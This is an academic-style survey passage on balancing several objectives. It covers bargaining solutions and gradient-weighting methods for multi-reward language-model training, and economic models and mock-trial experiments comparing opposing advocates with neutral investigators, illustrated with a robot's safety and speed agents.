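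The usual disagreement point in this field is the nadir, which combines each objective's worst score on the frontier. With three or more objectives, finding the nadir means exploring extreme designs that nobody is likely to want. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (Binois, Habbal and Picheny, 2021) describes a substitute that takes less computation, which is to find the best design for each objective separately and then take each objective's worst score among those designs. The resulting point can be better or worse than the true nadir. Another option is to treat each objective as a player that controls some of the design variables, and use the equilibrium of their game as the disagreement point. This requires deciding which objective controls which variables.

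Users can also set the disagreement point to the worst score they would accept on each objective. Suppose the robot's owner sets limits of 0.3 for speed and 0 for safety. Binois and colleagues define the ideal point as each objective's best score over all designs, so it stays at (1, 1). With the new disagreement point, the target moves from (0.618, 0.618) to (0.690, 0.557).

Changing a score's units does not affect the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but replacing the score with its logarithm can change which design is chosen. To prevent this, the 2019 paper also proposes a version that compares ranks instead of scores. In one example with 5,000 random designs and two objectives, this version selects a design that ranks about 1,200th on both.

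However, ranks depend on how the designer samples the designs. If the robot's sampled designs are spread evenly over safety's share of the budget, the rank-based compromise is an even split, with scores of (0.5, 0.707). If they are spread evenly over the safety score, the compromise has scores of (0.75, 0.5).

### The case for tuned fixed weights

The plain sum that Navon and colleagues used for comparison weighted every task equally, so it may have been easy to beat. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that even an unweighted sum, combined with standard techniques for regularization and for stabilizing training, matched or beat more complex methods on popular tests, including in reinforcement learning. Regularization keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, and their analysis suggests that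 many of the specialized methods work partly as regularization.

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found, in a large comparison on language and vision tasks, that well-chosen fixed weights matched the specialized methods both in training and on new data. It also found that results were highly sensitive to training settings, and warned that earlier studies had not tuned their baselines enough. It left open whether the same holds for reinforcement learning. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) adds that methods which need a gradient for every task use a lot of memory.

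These findings match what the theory of supporting weights predicts for a convex frontier, where a bargaining rule can only help find good weights. That could still be useful. Fixing one weight and trying every combination of five values for the others takes 25 training runs with three objectives, but nearly ten million with QM9's eleven. Someone also has to judge which result is best, and that requires knowing what people want. A bargaining rule avoids both the search and the judgment, though its compromise may not be the one people would have chosen.

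### Language models with several rewards

Language models trained by reinforcement learning are a harder test for fixed weights, because training is noisy and some objectives are much easier to learn than others. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* presents two ways to adapt the reward during training. One keeps the designer's weights but multiplies the combined reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model extends the frontier reached so far. The results were mixed. With equal weights and GRPO, for example, clarity rose from 0.935 to 0.955 while accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825.

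The other method changes the weights themselves. It favors objectives whose gradients have a large inner product with the sum of all the gradients. In the example with two parameters, this inner product is 70 for speed and −5 for safety, so the method would shift weight towards speed. Nash-MTL instead gives safety the larger weight.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO to solve math problems accurately, concisely and clearly. Each row averages the best versions of the model found during training.

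| Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted from gradients | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, half on accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, a quarter on accuracy | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Fixed, a quarter on accuracy, constant learning rate | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

The adaptive method clearly beats the three fixed settings in the rows below it. But the last row, from the paper's experiment with the other method, almost matches it, and the main difference is that the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, stayed constant. The same thing happened with REINFORCE, a simpler training algorithm. Adaptive weights reached an accuracy of 0.802 and a clarity of 0.868 with 1,202 tokens, while equal fixed weights with a constant learning rate reached an accuracy of 0.798 and a clarity of 0.994 with 872 tokens.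 This is the kind of sensitivity to training settings that the 2022 comparison warned about.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method meant to reduce the computation spent on separate gradients. PAMA looks for a Pareto stationary point using advantages, which measure how much better an output scores than expected. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, He and Maghsudi estimate that combining the objectives this way takes about ten operations instead of a trillion. In their tests on three models with up to seven billion parameters, PAMA did better overall than a fixed weighted sum on pairs of goals such as humor and length.

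However, PAMA did badly on mathematics. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports an accuracy of only 0.36 with GRPO, using a reimplementation because the original code was not public. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, and its formula then reduces to using the lowest advantage. The model therefore learns nothing from an answer that does no better than expected on one objective, which may explain the low accuracy. Pareto stationarity is also a weak guarantee, since any policy that is best for a single objective satisfies it, even if that policy does badly on the others.

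In 2026, Lu and Jiang compared nine methods, including PAMA and Nash-MTL. On the mathematics problems, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, meaning that one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. Accuracy was always the objective that fell. Training on the other objectives caused most of the drop in accuracy. A small Qwen2.5 model finished at 0.535 when trained only for accuracy, but at 0.359 when trained on the equally weighted sum of all three rewards.

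Neither method solved the problem. On that model, PAMA never learned the task, and under Nash-MTL accuracy fell by at least 0.10 from its peak. In theory, small Nash-MTL steps improve every objective, but that result assumes exact gradients and applies to the training data. The experiment estimated gradients from sampled answers and measured accuracy on new problems. The gradients also showed little of the conflict that the rule is designed to resolve.

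On a test of following instructions, Nash-MTL was no better overall than equal weights:

| Method | Helpfulness | Following constraints | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

Nash-MTL's helpfulness also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the other two.

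Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, uses the covariance between an objective's reward and the training signal, which shows whether the two tend to rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and correct, scoring 1 for accuracy and 0 for both conciseness and clarity, and the other half are short and wrong, with the opposite scores. The correct answers total 1 and the wrong ones total 2, so training on the sum makes wrong answers more common. The covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.25, a sign of this problem. COVER raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target.

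With the highest target, COVER raised the small Qwen2.5 model's final accuracy in mathematics from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Accuracy's share of the total weight rose from a third to 74%, so much of the gain may come from weighting accuracy more heavily. Lower targets, within the normal range of the covariance, did not help. On the instruction test, Lu and Jiang also trained a model with COVER's average weights held fixed. It scored slightly lower than COVER on following constraints, at 0.676, but higher on helpfulness, at 0.764.

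The best evidence for methods like Nash-MTL comes from a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B. When Lu and Jiang trained it with REINFORCE, equal weighting was the only method whose accuracy fell substantially, by 0.20 from its peak. But this drop disappeared when they used GRPO instead.

As of 2026, these experiments do not show that bargaining over gradients reaches compromises that well-tuned fixed weights cannot. The comparisons that favor Nash-MTL mostly set it against equal weights, so they don't show whether it finds a good compromise in fewer training runs than tuning the weights would. A fair test would give both methods the same number of training runs, including those used to choose weights, learning rates and other settings.

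## Why opposing advocates may uncover more than one neutral investigator

To use either fixed weights or a bargaining rule, a designer needs to know what each policy would achieve, such as how much safety a given share of the robot's budget would provide. The designer can assign this research to one neutral investigator or to two advocates who each look for evidence on one side. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two advocates may find more, even if they are no better at searching, because some rewards give a single investigator no reason to look at both sides.

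### Why one investigator stops early

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the setup, in which an arbiter chooses among three decisions. For the robot, these could be moving budget to safety, moving budget to speed, or keeping the present division. The arbiter moves budget to one side if there is evidence for that side only, and keeps the present division if there is evidence for both sides or neither.

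Looking for evidence on one side costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, independently of the search on the other side. The arbiter can reward decisions but not evidence, because decisions are easier to verify than the quality of evidence.

Suppose a single investigator earns a bonus *w* if the arbiter changes the division in either direction, and nothing otherwise. One search leads to a change with probability *x*, so it brings an expected profit of *xw* − *K*. After two searches, the arbiter changes the division only if exactly one succeeded, so the expected profit is 2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K*. Two searches are at least as profitable as one only if

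*x*(1 − 2*x*)*w* ≥ *K*.

No bonus is large enough if *x* is one half or more, because the left side is then zero or negative. When an investigator is already looking for safety evidence, also looking for speed evidence earns it the bonus if only the speed search succeeds, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). If both searches succeed, which has probability *x*², the findings cancel out and the investigator loses the bonus it would have earned from the safety evidence alone.

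Now suppose there are two advocates, and each earns *w* only if the arbiter moves budget to its side. An advocate wins if it finds evidence and its rival does not, so it searches if

*x*(1 − *x*)*w* ≥ *K*.

The rival's evidence can still cost the advocate its bonus, but the advocate's own search never can. The table compares the two arrangements:

| | *x* = 0.3 | *x* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the investigator's second search wins the bonus | 0.21 | 0.24 |
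| Chance that the second search loses the bonus | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Smallest bonus that makes one investigator search both sides | 8.3*K* | None |
| Smallest bonus that makes each advocate search | 4.8*K* | 4.2*K* |
| Expected total pay for one investigator who searches both sides | 3.5*K* | – |
| Expected total pay for two advocates | 2*K* | 2*K* |

The advocates' expected pay just covers the cost of two searches.

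Paying the investigator for keeping the present division does not help. If this payment is smaller than the payment for a change, a second search is still unprofitable whenever *x* is one half or more. If it is equal or larger, the investigator can collect it without searching.

The calculation also assumes that the investigator decides on both searches in advance. If it sees the first result before starting the second search, it will skip the second whenever the first finds anything, however small *x* is, because more evidence could only make it lose the bonus.

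An investigator that can hide evidence will search both sides for the same bonus as an advocate, because it can discard one of two conflicting findings. But the arbiter then makes the wrong decision whenever both searches succeed, which happens 36% of the time if *x* is 0.6.

Advocates can hide evidence too. Suppose the safety agent's crash tests show that the robot is safer than anyone thought. The safety agent has no reason to report this, and if the speed agent has found nothing, the arbiter keeps giving safety more of the budget than it needs. Opposing advocates can therefore make an arbiter too reluctant to change anything.

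### Rewarding the evidence itself

An AI designer may not have to base rewards on the decision. If the designer can recognize good evidence, it can pay *K*/*x* for each piece, which is 3.3*K* when *x* is 0.3 and 1.7*K* when *x* is 0.6. One investigator then searches both sides, because a finding on one side no longer reduces the reward for a finding on the other. The expected total pay is 2*K*, the same as with two advocates, so the argument for using two advocates no longer holds.

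Some evidence is easy to reward this way. For example, a program can check whether a reported crash recurs under the same conditions. But if every crash earns the same reward, an agent may report hundreds of variations on one trivial crash. To prevent this, the designer has to reward each finding by how much it should change the decision, which requires much of the judgment the designer wanted the agents to support.

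In *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) extends Dewatripont and Tirole's approach to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision. Kim finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as opposing advocates, and that the decision maker prefers partisan advocacy to the alternatives.

A partisan can need less pay than a neutral investigator because it also gains when its evidence changes the decision. Suppose *x* is 0.6 and the safety agent values a move towards safety at 2*K*, apart from any pay. If the speed agent is also searching, the safety agent's search has a 0.24 probability of producing such a move, which is worth 0.48*K* to the safety agent. Payment for evidence has to cover only the remaining 0.52*K*, so 0.9*K* per piece is enough, compared with 1.7*K* for a neutral investigator.

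This saving matters less for artificial agents, whose rewards are usually numbers in a training program and cost nothing to increase. For them, *K* would be something like a penalty for using computation. When *x* is 0.3, the designer can give one investigator a larger bonus. A larger bonus makes no difference when *x* is 0.6, so the designer still has a reason to use two agents if the reward depends only on the decision.

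### Searching in turn

The two-advocate arrangement becomes more expensive if the advocates see each other's results partway through. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods. Once the speed agent has found evidence, the safety agent can no longer win. It can at best keep the present division, so it will go on searching only if it is also paid for that outcome. But then it can also earn money when neither side has found anything.

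Suppose evidence for each side exists with probability 0.8, and a one-period search finds existing evidence half the time. The first search succeeds with probability 0.4. If it fails, the evidence is less likely to exist, and the next search succeeds with probability one third. Under Beniers and colleagues' formulas, where *K* is the cost of one search, each agent must receive 3*K* if the arbiter keeps the present division and 6*K* if its own side wins. On average, each agent earns 1.4*K* more than its searches cost.

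The designer can reduce this profit to 0.2*K* by letting the safety agent finish both of its search periods before the speed agent begins. The speed agent's reward can then depend on what the safety agent found. If the safety agent found evidence, the speed agent earns a bonus for keeping the present division; otherwise, it earns one for moving budget to speed. In both cases, it needs evidence to earn the bonus. But the process then takes four periods instead of two.

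Government budgeting often relies on opposing advocates. Spending ministries argue for more money, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut their proposals.

Taking turns can also avoid unnecessary searches. Beniers and colleagues describe a 1995 model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which a firm is inclined to make more of an existing product. Its sales department first looks for evidence for a new product. The production department looks for evidence against it only if the sales department succeeds, because otherwise the firm would keep the existing product.

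### Learning from silence

Advocates can also be useful when they already have their information and need no incentive to search. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin compares an arbiter who investigates alone with one who listens to two interested parties. Shin finds that the adversarial procedure is strictly better, even if the arbiter's own investigation is on average as informative as the parties' knowledge.

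Suppose, for example, that a robot's brakes are equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The safety agent has a 90% chance of learning the truth, and the speed agent has a 10% chance. Each can prove what it knows but stays silent if the truth hurts its case, and neither can prove that it knows nothing. A neutral investigator has a 50% chance of learning the truth, the average of the two agents' chances.

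If the brakes are unreliable, the safety agent proves it 90% of the time. If they are reliable, the speed agent proves it 10% of the time. Both agents are therefore silent in 10% of the unreliable cases and 90% of the reliable ones, so when both are silent, there is a 90% chance that the brakes are reliable. An arbiter who assumes the brakes are reliable whenever both agents are silent is right in all of the reliable cases and 90% of the unreliable ones, or 95% overall. The neutral investigator, who has to guess half the time, is right 75% of the time.

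The whole advantage comes from how the arbiter interprets silence. If it tossed a coin whenever both agents were silent, it would also be right only 75% of the time. To interpret silence correctly, the arbiter must know which agent is better informed. If it wrongly thought the speed agent was better informed, it would treat silence as a sign that the brakes were unreliable and be right just 55% of the time.

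Shin attributes the result to increasing returns. In the example, the arbiter's accuracy depends only on the better-informed agent. If the speed agent has a 10% chance of learning the truth, raising the safety agent's chance from 0 to 10% adds no accuracy, but each percentage point above 10% adds half a point. With a neutral investigator, every percentage point from zero up adds half a point. In this simplified version, the advocates have no advantage if they are equally well informed.

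Opposing interests can also help an arbiter who never thinks about the parties' motives. In a 1986 model by Milgrom and Roberts, which Beniers and colleagues summarize, such an arbiter learns only what someone presents. Conflicting preferences among the parties make it more likely that someone will present the relevant facts.

### Extreme evidence and averages

Advocates usually present their most favorable evidence, which may seem less informative than a balanced summary. Kobayashi and Froeb compare the two approaches as statistical estimates. In their adversarial procedure, the court bases its estimate on each side's most favorable piece of evidence, while in their inquisitorial procedure, it uses the average of a sample.

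Suppose ten crash tests give results drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the arbiter wants to estimate the center of that range, 0.5. The safety agent presents the worst result, the speed agent presents the best, and the arbiter takes the midpoint. The average squared error of this estimate is 1/(2 × 11 × 12), or 0.0038, compared with 1/120, or 0.0083, for the average of all ten results. The arbiter therefore gets a more accurate estimate from the best and worst results than from the average of all ten.

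The extremes work well here because the possible results have sharp limits, and the true center lies halfway between those limits. The highest and lowest of ten results are usually close to them. If the results follow a bell curve, there are no limits, and the extremes vary widely from one set of tests to another. With ten tests, the midpoint between the extremes then has about 0.19 times the variance of a single result, compared with 0.10 times for the average.

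The midpoint also depends on how many tests each side can run. Suppose the two agents run separate tests with results spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the speed agent runs ten tests and the safety agent runs two, the speed agent's highest result will average 0.91 and the safety agent's lowest will average 0.33. Their midpoint will average 0.62 instead of 0.5. An arbiter can correct for this if it knows how many tests each agent ran, but not if it sees only the results it was given.

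In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) find a similar problem in trials. For a given level of justice, the adversarial procedure always has lower social costs. But the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all spending on the investigation, whereas adversarial parties can spend only what they can afford. A designer who runs both agents can avoid this problem by giving them equal budgets. But when the agents work for different companies, the richer company can buy more tests.

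### Competing interpretations

Two sides can disagree about what the evidence means even after both have seen all of it. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, study a court choosing between two interpretations. Each side proposes a statistical model of how the evidence arose, and the court tries to pick the model with the higher likelihood, the probability it assigns to that evidence.

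If the court can always tell which model is more likely, competition forces both sides to propose the most likely one. Whenever one side exaggerates, the other can win with a slightly more likely model that also suits it better. A skilled neutral expert would also have chosen the most likely model.

Real courts make mistakes. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the likelihoods of the two models, Froeb and colleagues assume that the court chooses the first with probability

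*L*₁*ᵏ*/(*L*₁*ᵏ* + *L*₂*ᵏ*),

where *k* measures how well the court can tell them apart. Suppose the first model is twice as likely as the second. The court chooses it half the time if *k* is 0, two thirds of the time if *k* is 1 and 97% of the time if *k* is 5. Because an unlikely model now has some chance of winning, each side exaggerates. The court's decisions then tend to favor whichever side has the more extreme and less likely model.

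For example, suppose the evidence fits best with 10 accidents a year, but high estimates remain plausible over a wider range than low ones, so that an estimate of 12 has the same likelihood as an estimate of 9. If the likelihood follows half of a bell curve on each side of 10 and *k* is 1, the safety agent's best claim is 12.3 accidents and the speed agent's is 9.2. The arbiter accepts the higher claim 42% of the time, so its decision averages 10.5. The average is above 10 because the safety agent can exaggerate much further than the speed agent, even though it loses more often.

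The bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing models or gets more evidence. In the accident example, raising *k* from 1 to 4 halves the bias. Opposing advocates may therefore work well for an arbiter who can recognize a good analysis but could not produce one. If the arbiter can barely tell good analyses from bad ones, it has more to gain from a neutral expert, provided it can find one.

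### The cost of testimony and lies

Advocacy can also waste money. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2011) study a dispute over an amount, such as the damages one party owes another. Both parties know the true amount, but the arbiter knows only the mean and spread of the bell curve it comes from.

In the simplest version, testimony is always true but costs a fixed amount. Under the adversarial procedure, the parties decide whether to testify. If neither does, the arbiter awards the mean. A party therefore testifies only if the truth is better for it than the mean by at least the cost of testifying. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the arbiter decides whether to hear a party without knowing whether the testimony will make much difference.

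Suppose testimony costs 1 and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. The total cost to society is the cost of testimony plus the squared error of the decision, multiplied by a weight for how much accuracy matters. Emons and Fluet's formulas then give these average costs:

| Weight on accuracy | The parties decide whether to testify | The arbiter decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.20 (hears nobody) |
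| 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 (either choice) |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.00 (hears one party) |

The adversarial procedure has a lower total loss when the weight on accuracy is between about 0.4 and 3.4. In that range, it helps that the parties testify only when the arbiter's default is far from the truth. They testify too often if accuracy matters less than this, and leave too many moderate errors uncorrected if it matters more.

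In the full version, the parties can also exaggerate. Doing so costs κ times the square of the exaggeration, because bigger lies need more fabricated support. A party that has to testify alone exaggerates by 1/(2κ). If κ is 0.25, it exaggerates by 2, at a cost of 1. The arbiter expects this, subtracts 2 and arrives at the truth. The money is wasted, but being honest would leave the party worse off, because the arbiter would still subtract 2.

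If the arbiter makes both parties testify and averages their corrected claims, each claim has half as much influence. Each party then exaggerates by only 1, at a cost of 0.25. If testifying has a fixed cost of 0.1 per party, hearing one party costs 1.1 and hearing both costs 0.7. The adversarial procedure can't achieve this saving because its parties never both choose to testify. Emons and Fluet find that the inquisitorial procedure is better, however much accuracy matters, when exaggeration is a large part of the cost and the arbiter knows little beforehand.

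In their inquisitorial procedure, the arbiter only controls who speaks and still gets all its information from the interested parties. The results therefore show that a designer can use opposing advocates without letting them decide when to testify, but they are not evidence for using a neutral investigator.

The arbiter can correct the exaggerations only because a false claim is harder to make convincing the further it is from the truth. If an AI agent can write a convincing false report as easily as a true one, the arbiter learns nothing from the agent's claims unless it can check them.

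### When a second advocate reduces the evidence

An extra advocate can even leave the arbiter with less information. Suppose the safety agent can run a test that has an 80% chance of revealing whether the brakes are reliable. Its payoff is the probability the arbiter assigns to the brakes being unreliable, minus 0.3 if it runs the test. As before, reliable and unreliable brakes are equally likely, and an agent can hide unfavorable results.

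If the safety agent is the only advocate and the arbiter expects it to run the test, the arbiter lowers its probability that the brakes are unreliable from 50% to 17% when the agent presents no proof. The test finds proof 40% of the time, and presenting it makes that probability 100% instead of 17%. The agent's average gain from testing is 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.33, so the test is worth running. The arbiter makes the right decision 90% of the time.

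Next, we add a speed agent that has a 50% chance of learning the truth at no cost. If both agents stay silent, the speed agent's silence suggests it has no proof of reliable brakes, so the probability of unreliable brakes is 29% instead of 17%. Proof from the safety agent now raises this probability by less, and the average gain falls to 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.29. The safety agent therefore stops testing. The arbiter must rely on the speed agent's weaker information and is right only 75% of the time.

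When the safety agent works alone, it runs the test only because the arbiter expects it to. If the arbiter expected no test, it would not treat silence as a bad sign, and the test would no longer be worth running. When the speed agent is also present, the safety agent does not run the test, regardless of what the arbiter expects.

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* notes that adversarial procedures help reveal information in many settings but not all, and that earlier research mostly assumed that the parties already had their information. This assumption matters in the brake example, because adding the speed agent could not have discouraged the safety agent from collecting information it already had.

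The example also depends on what one agent expects another to believe. A safety agent with proof that the brakes are unreliable expects the speed agent's silence to move the arbiter towards the truth, so it has less to gain from presenting the proof. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* studies the more general question of how someone should expect new information to change the beliefs of a person who disagrees with them.

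Reporting costs can also make agents withhold information they already have. Emons and Fluet, in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, find that competing parties then typically do not reveal everything. The arbiter may get a better result by barring one of them from reporting.

Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica found that competing parties reveal no less information than they would choose to reveal together, provided each party can bring about any outcome that is more informative on its own. The brake example does not meet this condition, because the speed agent cannot run the safety agent's better test. A designer can come closer to meeting it by giving both agents the same testing tools and paying for the tests.

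### Choosing a procedure

These models make different assumptions, so none of them gives a general verdict. The table shows which conditions favor each procedure:

| What matters | Opposing advocates have the advantage if | An investigator or an active arbiter has the advantage if |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards (Dewatripont and Tirole) | Rewards depend only on the decision, and searches often succeed | The designer can reward evidence directly, which makes a second agent unnecessary |
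| Agents' own interests (Kim) | Agents care about the result, so they need less pay | – |
| Existing knowledge (Shin) | The arbiter can draw correct conclusions from silence | The arbiter misjudges which side is better informed |
| Pattern of the evidence (Kobayashi and Froeb) | Results have sharp limits | Results follow a bell curve |
| Skill in comparing analyses (Froeb and colleagues) | The arbiter can tell which analysis is better, or there is a lot of evidence | The arbiter often picks the worse analysis, but a neutral expert is available |
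| Importance of accuracy (Emons and Fluet) | Accuracy is moderately important | Accuracy matters very little or a great deal |
| Exaggeration (Emons and Fluet) | Exaggeration adds little to the cost | Exaggeration adds a lot to the cost, and the arbiter knows little beforehand |
| Resources (Demougin and Deffains) | Both sides can pay for a proper investigation | One side cannot |

A designer can also combine the procedures. Emons and Fluet suggest an arbiter who refuses testimony when accuracy hardly matters, summons one or both parties when it matters a great deal, and otherwise lets the parties decide. For the robot, the arbiter might ignore disputes about the color of the warning lights, require both agents to report on the brakes, and let them decide whether to raise problems with the battery.

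## What experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure found

Models of advocacy depend on assumptions about how people search for evidence, argue and judge. Psychologists and economists have tested some of these assumptions in mock trials since the early 1970s. Most experiments measured what a judge learned or how accurate the verdict was, and hardly any involved a choice between competing values.

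### One presenter or two

A judge who questions the witnesses has to read the file beforehand. Damaska warns in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) that such a judge forms an early theory of the case and may then be more receptive to evidence that fits it. He examines in detail a 1972 experiment by John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind, which tested whether hearing two opposing presenters weakens a judge's bias.

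The judges were college students who had to decide whether a man attacked in a tavern had used lawful force to defend himself. The researchers led half of them to expect that he was guilty. Every judge heard the same 50 statements of fact, 25 for each side. In the adversarial version, one student read the statements against the man and another read those in his favor. In the inquisitorial version, one student read all 50.

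Judges without a prior expectation reached similar verdicts under both procedures. Those who expected guilt convicted significantly more often after hearing a single presenter than after hearing opposing presenters. This difference was largest partway through the evidence, when they had heard only the statements that pointed to guilt.

Damaska accepts these findings but denies that they show which procedure is better at finding the truth. The case had no correct answer, so the biased judges may have been right to convict. The judges also took every statement as true, which makes the experiment more like closing arguments than the examination of witnesses. The judge did not ask questions in either version, although an active judge is what defines inquisitorial procedure.

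The experiment suggests that an arbiter who leans towards speed may resist that bias better if separate agents present the cases for speed and for safety. It is not evidence that separate agents would discover more facts, because every judge heard the same ones.

### Which side searches harder

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied how lawyers search for evidence. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case. Each student bought facts from the experimenters, at a price that rose with every purchase, and then chose which to give the judge. Partisan lawyers represented one side, and their pay depended partly on the verdict. Neutral lawyers were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters set the share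 of discovered facts that favored the lawyer's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

Partisan lawyers bought significantly more facts than neutral lawyers only when the evidence was going against them, about 26 compared with 20. The judge received between 18 and 20 different facts under every arrangement, with no reliable difference between arrangements.

The mix of facts did change. In this table, the first number in each pair is the share that favored one side and the second is the share that favored the other:

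| Facts the lawyers found | Two neutral lawyers | One partisan for the first side, one neutral lawyer | Two opposing partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | about 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |

Partisans gave the judge almost none of the facts that hurt their own side. When two of them faced each other, the withholding roughly canceled out, and the shift from 25–75 to 36–64 came from unequal effort. The lawyer with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, and the lawyer with the stronger case bought 17. If each gave the judge only favorable facts, the judge would receive about 7 for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger, or 35% and 65%. If both had bought the same number, the judge would have seen the original 25–75 split.

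Lind and colleagues point out that this shift helps if the first facts were unrepresentative by chance, because further investigation corrects the error, but if those facts were representative, it makes the stronger case look weaker than it is. The experiment ended when the lawyers sent their facts to the judge, so it did not measure whether verdicts improved.

It also did not test Dewatripont and Tirole's argument about investigators whose pay depends on the decision, because the neutral lawyers' pay did not.

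### When one side knows a damaging fact

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) gave a piece of discrediting information to the party who deserved to lose. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the search for and presentation of facts, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

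The better procedure depended on what the deserving party knew. The inquisitorial procedure brought out more of the truth and led to more accurate decisions when that party had no information about the damaging fact, but the adversarial procedure did better on both measures when the party had a clue to it. A likely explanation is that the deserving party has a stronger interest than the referee in asking the right questions, but needs a clue to know what they are.

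How a designer shares data between agents may affect which procedure works better. Suppose the speed agent has seen logs of brake failures and the safety agent doesn't know the logs exist. Having the two argue against each other may then work less well than having the arbiter question the speed agent. Giving the safety agent an index of the speed agent's files could be enough to make the argument between them work better.

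In *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004), Block and Parker used part of the same data to study cases in which the fact stayed hidden. Shin's model predicts that adversarial judges do better in such cases, because they can learn from the silence of the better-informed party. But in the experiment, inquisitorial judges were more accurate. An earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (2000), reports that the judges did not reason as Shin assumed.

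Judges in the adversarial procedure were also more likely to divide the disputed money equally, which fits the prediction of Dewatripont and Tirole's model that advocacy leads to moderate decisions. But one party in each case deserved to win, and the judges split the money because they had not found out which one.

### Competing experts

In *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), Boudreau and McCubbins gave participants math problems with indisputable answers from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each problem, and they won 50 cents if they were right or lost 50 cents if they were wrong. Two other participants acted as experts, who saw the solution before each problem and recommended an answer. One expert earned money when those answering were right, and the other earned money when they were wrong, but those answering did not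 know which expert was which.

Participants did better than a control group that worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts' recommendations. The gain came from problems on which both experts told the truth, including the one who stood to profit from a wrong answer. They seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were probably right.

Participants improved further when experts faced a penalty for lying or a chance that someone would check their statements. Small penalties could work as well as large ones. Participants also did better when the experts could exchange reasons, even though the experts in that version always recommended different answers. Hearing the reasons apparently helped participants judge which answer was correct.

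These comparisons show that two opposed experts are better than none, but do not establish whether two are better than one. Other researchers compared one informed sender with two who had conflicting interests, and found that adding the second sender did not improve decisions and made the senders worse off.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, compared participants with low and high SAT mathematics scores. Competing experts alone did not raise the low scorers' performance to the level of the high scorers. Penalties, checks and exchanged reasons did, but they were less successful at raising performance on hard problems to the level of easy ones.

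### Trial as a disagreement point

A trial can be more than a way to find the truth. It is also what happens if two parties fail to settle, so the procedure affects what they agree to outside court. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) tested this with 234 students from two universities in Lausanne, who played a game about medical negligence:

1. A doctor decides whether to be careful. Care costs between 20 and 90 points, drawn at random, and lowers the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%.
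2. If the patient suffers harm, worth 100 points, the doctor states the most they will pay and the patient states the least they will accept. If the two amounts are compatible, the doctor pays the midpoint.
3. Otherwise they go to trial. Both decide at the same time how much to spend on their case, and each pays their own costs. If the patient wins, the doctor pays 100 points in damages.

The doctor deserves to win if he was careful, and otherwise the patient does. At trial, the deserving side wins unless the other side outspends it by a fixed margin, which represents the weight of the judge's own inquiries. The margin was 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. Each student played under only one procedure, for 20 rounds with settlement talks and 20 rounds without.

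The expected result of a trial is the disagreement point of the settlement talks. Suppose the doctor was careless and the margin is 20. The doctor will never spend more than the 100 points at stake, so the patient can guarantee a win by spending just over 80, for a gain of about 20. In equilibrium, the patient expects to gain 20 from a trial and the doctor expects to lose 100 in damages and legal costs. Both therefore prefer any settlement between 20 and 100, and the Nash solution is the midpoint, 60.

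The same reasoning gives the other cases:

| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Careless doctor: settlements both prefer to trial | 20 to 100 | 70 to 100 |
| Nash solution | 60 | 85 |
| Average settlement in the experiment | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Careful doctor: settlements both prefer to trial | 0 to 80 | 0 to 30 |
| Nash solution | 40 | 15 |
| Average settlement in the experiment | 58.1 | 37.6 |

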